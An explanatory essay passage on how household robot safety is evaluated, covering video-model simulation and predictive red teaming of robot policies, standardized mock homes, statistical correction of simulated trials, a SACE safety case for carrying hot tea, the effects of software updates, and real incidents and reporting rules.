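Someone has to build every object in an ordinary simulator, and liquids, cloth and people are hard to model. A video model trained on everyday footage and robot recordings can instead generate what the robot's cameras would probably see after each movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's Veo model in this way and compares its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy.

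The video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. It also predicted correctly that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most, a new background less, and soft toys lying around least. For these tests, an image generator edited a photograph of the scene, and the researchers then recreated the edited scene with real objects.

They used the same method to look for unsafe behaviour in scenes with a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand. They had a language model filter the candidate scenes and focused on those where the danger depended on how the robot moved. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot in the video touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The real robot did the same things when the researchers set up both scenes with props. Finding such behaviour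 in video first is clearly safer than finding it in a test with a person within the robot's reach.

The videos lasted only eight seconds, half as long as the robot's trip with the tea. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, and contact with small objects was unreliable. The model also underestimates success, but this isn't necessarily a safety margin, because a robot that fails to pick up the mug in the video never reaches the point where it could spill the tea.

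*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that needs no video. The method edits photographs of the starting scene to show a new condition, then measures how unfamiliar each edited photograph is to the robot's own network. Photographs above a threshold of unfamiliarity are flagged. The threshold is set on ordinary photographs to match the robot's normal failure rate, so if the robot normally succeeds 65 percent of the time, 35 percent of them are flagged. The predicted success rate under the new condition is the share of edited photographs that stay below the threshold.

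In more than 500 real trials under 12 conditions, the predictions for two policies were off by 10 and 19 percentage points on average. They are much too inaccurate to support a claim about rare accidents, but they can help identify which conditions need attention. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person standing close by made little difference. More training under the three conditions predicted to be worst multiplied the success rate there by two to seven.

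The earlier table of conditions for the hot drink doesn't include counter height. An engineer could easily leave it out, since a few centimetres make no difference to a person. A test like this could show that this row is missing before the robot reaches a home with an unusually low counter.

### Mock homes and real ones

Robots eventually have to be tested in a real room, whatever simulations predict. IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025) standardizes part of this testing. It specifies tests of door sills, ramps, loose cables, obstacles and lighting, and recommends a layout for a test home with several rooms and furniture of set dimensions. Laboratories that follow it should get comparable results. It covers only robots on wheels or tracks and does not deal with safety, but a maker could use the same test home for its own safety trials.

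Tsai and colleagues suggest one such trial, in which a robot hands someone a glass that is cold, warm or dangerously hot. The three glasses look almost the same, so the trial shows whether the robot senses temperature and acts on it. Some simulators can represent heat, but in a 2026 competition for simulated household robots, the robots received only images, distances and the positions of their own joints. With only that information, a robot could at best guess that a glass was hot by detecting steam in the images.

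They also want testers to search for failures instead of repeating a fixed list of tests. The tester starts with a realistic chore, changes one detail at a time, and builds on the changes that bring the robot closer to harm. Testers then run the worst cases in a physical test arena, with harmless substitutes such as water for tea. If a person has to intervene, the testers should record a rescue rather than a success.

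In a mock home, testers can roll a child-sized dummy out from behind the sofa 500 times, which they could not do in a family's home. Only real homes show how often a lid is loose, a cat is out or an owner has ignored the instructions. A maker needs data from both, because the risk depends on how the robot reacts to a condition and how often that condition occurs.

### How a few real trials correct many simulated ones

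Simulated trials are cheap but biased, and real ones are expensive but trustworthy. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The tester runs a large number N of simulated trials, plus a small number n of conditions both in simulation and on the real robot. The estimate of the real success rate is

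estimate = (average of N simulated results) + (average of real − simulated over the n pairs)

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. In an invented example, the robot delivers the tea without a spill in 97 percent of 10,000 simulated trips. In 100 paired trips, it succeeds 96 times in simulation and 93 times in reality. The correction is −3 percentage points, so the estimate is 94 percent.

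The benefit is a smaller margin of error. With the 100 real trips alone, the margin is about 5.0 points either way. If simulation and reality disagreed on only five of the 100 pairs, the combined estimate would have a margin of about 4.4 points, which would take about 130 real trips to reach without simulation. Badithela and colleagues similarly saved 20 to 25 percent of the real trials in their experiments. They also give an example in which the simulator was so inaccurate that it didn't help.

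A saving of a quarter is useful for estimating a success rate, but the method helps much less with rare accidents. Suppose all 300 pairs in a test agree. By the formula at the start of this section, simulation and reality could still disagree on up to 1 percent of trips, and the robot might spill the tea on those. Running another million simulated trips would not lower that limit.

The guarantee also requires the trial conditions to be drawn at random from a known mix. An operating domain normally lists the mugs, floors and lamps the maker allows, but not how common each one is. To use this method, the maker has to find out these frequencies, for example by surveying homes, and they may change when the robot goes on sale in another country.

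### A safety case for one hot drink

No single test can support a claim as strong as one scald in a million trips, so a safety case has to combine many pieces of evidence in a structured argument. In the SACE method, the top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then divides this into two claims, that the system is safe inside its stated operating context and that it remains safe when it leaves that context. These claims fit the two domains suggested earlier, a narrow one for delivering the tea and a wide one for not hurting anyone.

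SACE has eight stages. The table shows how a maker might apply them to a robot that carries one hot drink from the counter to a side table.

| Stage | What the maker writes | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The eight conditions set out earlier, plus counter height | Home surveys, sensor tests | Whether owners close the door and let the tea cool |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Tea lands on someone, the robot hits or falls on someone, the mug holds paint thinner | Expert analysis, searches in simulation, edited photographs | Scenarios nobody thought of |
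| 3. Safe operating concept | Latched lid, 60 °C limit, low speed near people, mug down if a condition fails | A check that every scenario has a measure against it | Measures that conflict, such as a fast stop and a level mug |
| 4. Safety requirements | A figure for each part, such as stopping within 35 cm | Calculations, independent review | Wrong assumptions, such as how fast children run |
| 5. Design | Speed cap outside the neural network, mug with a thermometer | Tests of each part | Safeguards that share one camera |
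| 6. Hazardous failures | Slipping grip, frozen camera image, flat battery | Deliberate faults in the laboratory | Two failures with one cause |
| 7. Operation outside the context | If the lid comes off or a toddler appears, slow down and put the mug down | Stopping tests with water, trials with a dummy | Whether the robot notices in time |
| 8. Verification | The whole errand meets the requirements | Simulated trips corrected by real ones, 3,000 trips in mock homes | Homes unlike the mock homes |

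Suppose the maker and a regulator accept one scald in a million trips, or about 15 a year in 10,000 homes. The maker can support this without three million trials by breaking a scald into steps. The robot makes 3,000 trips in mock homes without dropping the mug, so it drops the mug at most once in 1,000 trips. Engineers drop 300 closed mugs on purpose and no lid opens, so a lid opens in at most one fall in 100. If someone is close enough to be splashed in one case in ten, multiplying the three figures gives one scald in a million trips. (The two test results hold together with at least 90 percent confidence, not 95.)

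The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, and they may not be. One likely cause of a dropped mug is somebody bumping into the robot, and that person is then close enough to be scalded. If most drops happen this way, the "one in ten" chance that somebody is close enough becomes nearly one, and the limit rises to about 150 scalds a year. Under SACE, the maker should look for such common causes. Testing the lid and the grip separately would not reveal this one, regardless of the number of trials.

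A careful team could probably complete all eight stages for a robot that only carries drinks, but the second stage, finding the hazardous scenarios, is the weakest for a generalist robot. SACE calls for a separate argument that the list of scenarios is complete and correct, and nobody can credibly make that argument for a robot that accepts any request. The later stages all depend on the list. If it omits serving food to a guest with a peanut allergy, the maker writes no requirement about allergies, and the robot can pass every test and still hurt someone.

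A maker with enough money and robots can run more trials, so the large numbers needed don't make verification weaker, though an engineer might argue that they do. But more trips with tea will never show that peanuts matter. The claim about leaving the operating context doesn't solve this either, since a robot that doesn't know peanuts matter won't notice that it has left.

### What a software update does to the evidence

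SACE's top claim covers the robot's whole operational life, but the guidance covers only the work before the robot goes into use. A household robot will change long after that. Suppose the maker retrains the neural network so that the robot can also clean the hob. The 300 dropped mugs still count as evidence because the lid hasn't changed, and so do the tests of the speed cap if the cap runs outside the network. But the old network made the 3,000 trips without a drop, so the maker has to repeat them or show why they still apply.

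This is manageable for one task. At a minute per trip, 3,000 trips take 50 hours, or five with ten robots. Testing 20 such tasks takes 1,000 robot-hours. If the maker also wants 3,000 trials of every ordered pair of tasks, ten robots would have to work day and night for about 80 days, even if each pair took only a minute. A company that updates its software every month can't do that with ten robots, so it has to either argue that most pairs don't matter or buy many more robots.

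Frequent updates also give a maker more chances to pass a test by luck. A robot that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a maker tests 20 such versions and plans to release whichever one passes, on average one will pass by luck. An assessor should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed, and the maker should fix the number of trials in advance.

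An easier check is to run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 simulated scenes and examine the scenes where only the new version fails. This catches many accidental changes if the simulator can represent the hazard. The maker can then release the update to 100 homes first. If each robot carries four drinks a day, together they would make 3,000 trips in about a week. Those families would be testing the software, so they should know this and agree to it.

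Sinha and colleagues want evaluation to be continuous, as it is for self-driving cars, and to grade failures by severity. In 30 days, 10,000 robots running the same version make 1.2 million trips. If the maker heard of no scalds in that time, and could be sure that it would have heard of any, that would support an upper limit of one scald per 400,000 trips, a lower limit than any laboratory is likely to be able to demonstrate.

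### Injuries, near misses and a lawsuit

Generalist robots have been in too few homes for too short a time to have an informative accident record. Existing cases mostly involve simpler machines, and they show the sort of situation that test plans leave out. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and emergency workers had to free her. Sleeping on the floor is ordinary in many Korean homes, but an engineer elsewhere might not think to test for it.

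At a chess tournament in Moscow in 2022, a robot arm grabbed a seven-year-old opponent's finger and broke it. Organisers said the boy had moved too soon after the robot's turn. A child moving too soon is easily foreseeable misuse, so this explanation counts against the robot's design.

In 2024, hackers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in American homes, shouted insults through the speakers and used one to chase a dog. Nobody was hurt, since a robot vacuum can do little harm, but the same access to a humanoid holding a kettle would be far more dangerous.

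Recalls are stronger evidence than individual anecdotes because someone has investigated the product and decided that it needs a remedy. But they come late, since several people usually have to report similar problems before anyone connects them. They also rarely provide the failure rate per hour of use that an assessor would need.

The most serious public allegations about a maker of home humanoids come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, who sued the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. According to the complaint, he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and one robot had malfunctioned and cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel claims that Figure fired him that September in retaliation for raising such concerns. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for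 poor performance, called the allegations false and said it would discredit them in court.

A complaint is one side's account. A dismissed employee has reasons to present it strongly, and the company has reasons to deny it. But whether the claim about skulls is true doesn't depend on why Gruendel lost the job. An independent laboratory could measure how hard the arm hits, as researchers have done with other robots and crash-test dummies, and publish the result. If the refrigerator was damaged as described, it was a near miss that injury statistics would not include.

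In the United States, manufacturers, importers and sellers must report hazardous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. In the EU, manufacturers must report accidents in which their product caused death or serious harm. Owners have no duty to report. The commission also estimates the number of injuries from the records of about 100 hospitals, but a nurse who treats a scald from hot tea may not record that a robot was involved.

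Many other events leave no public record. A family wipes up a spill and forgets it, a parent pulls a toddler out of the way, or a remote operator takes over just before the robot drops a pan. These near misses are far more common than injuries, so a maker that records them could find a fault much sooner. If one spill in ten scalds somebody, counting spills gives the maker ten times as many events to learn from as counting scalds.

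The robot could record many of these events itself. It can log every dropped object, every hard stop close to a person and every intervention by an operator, together with the software version. Doing this without storing video would limit the intrusion on the family. The log should also include the number of trips, because ten dropped mugs in 1,000 trips is a much worse record than ten in a million. The reporting rules above do not require makers to publish either the number of events or the number of trips.
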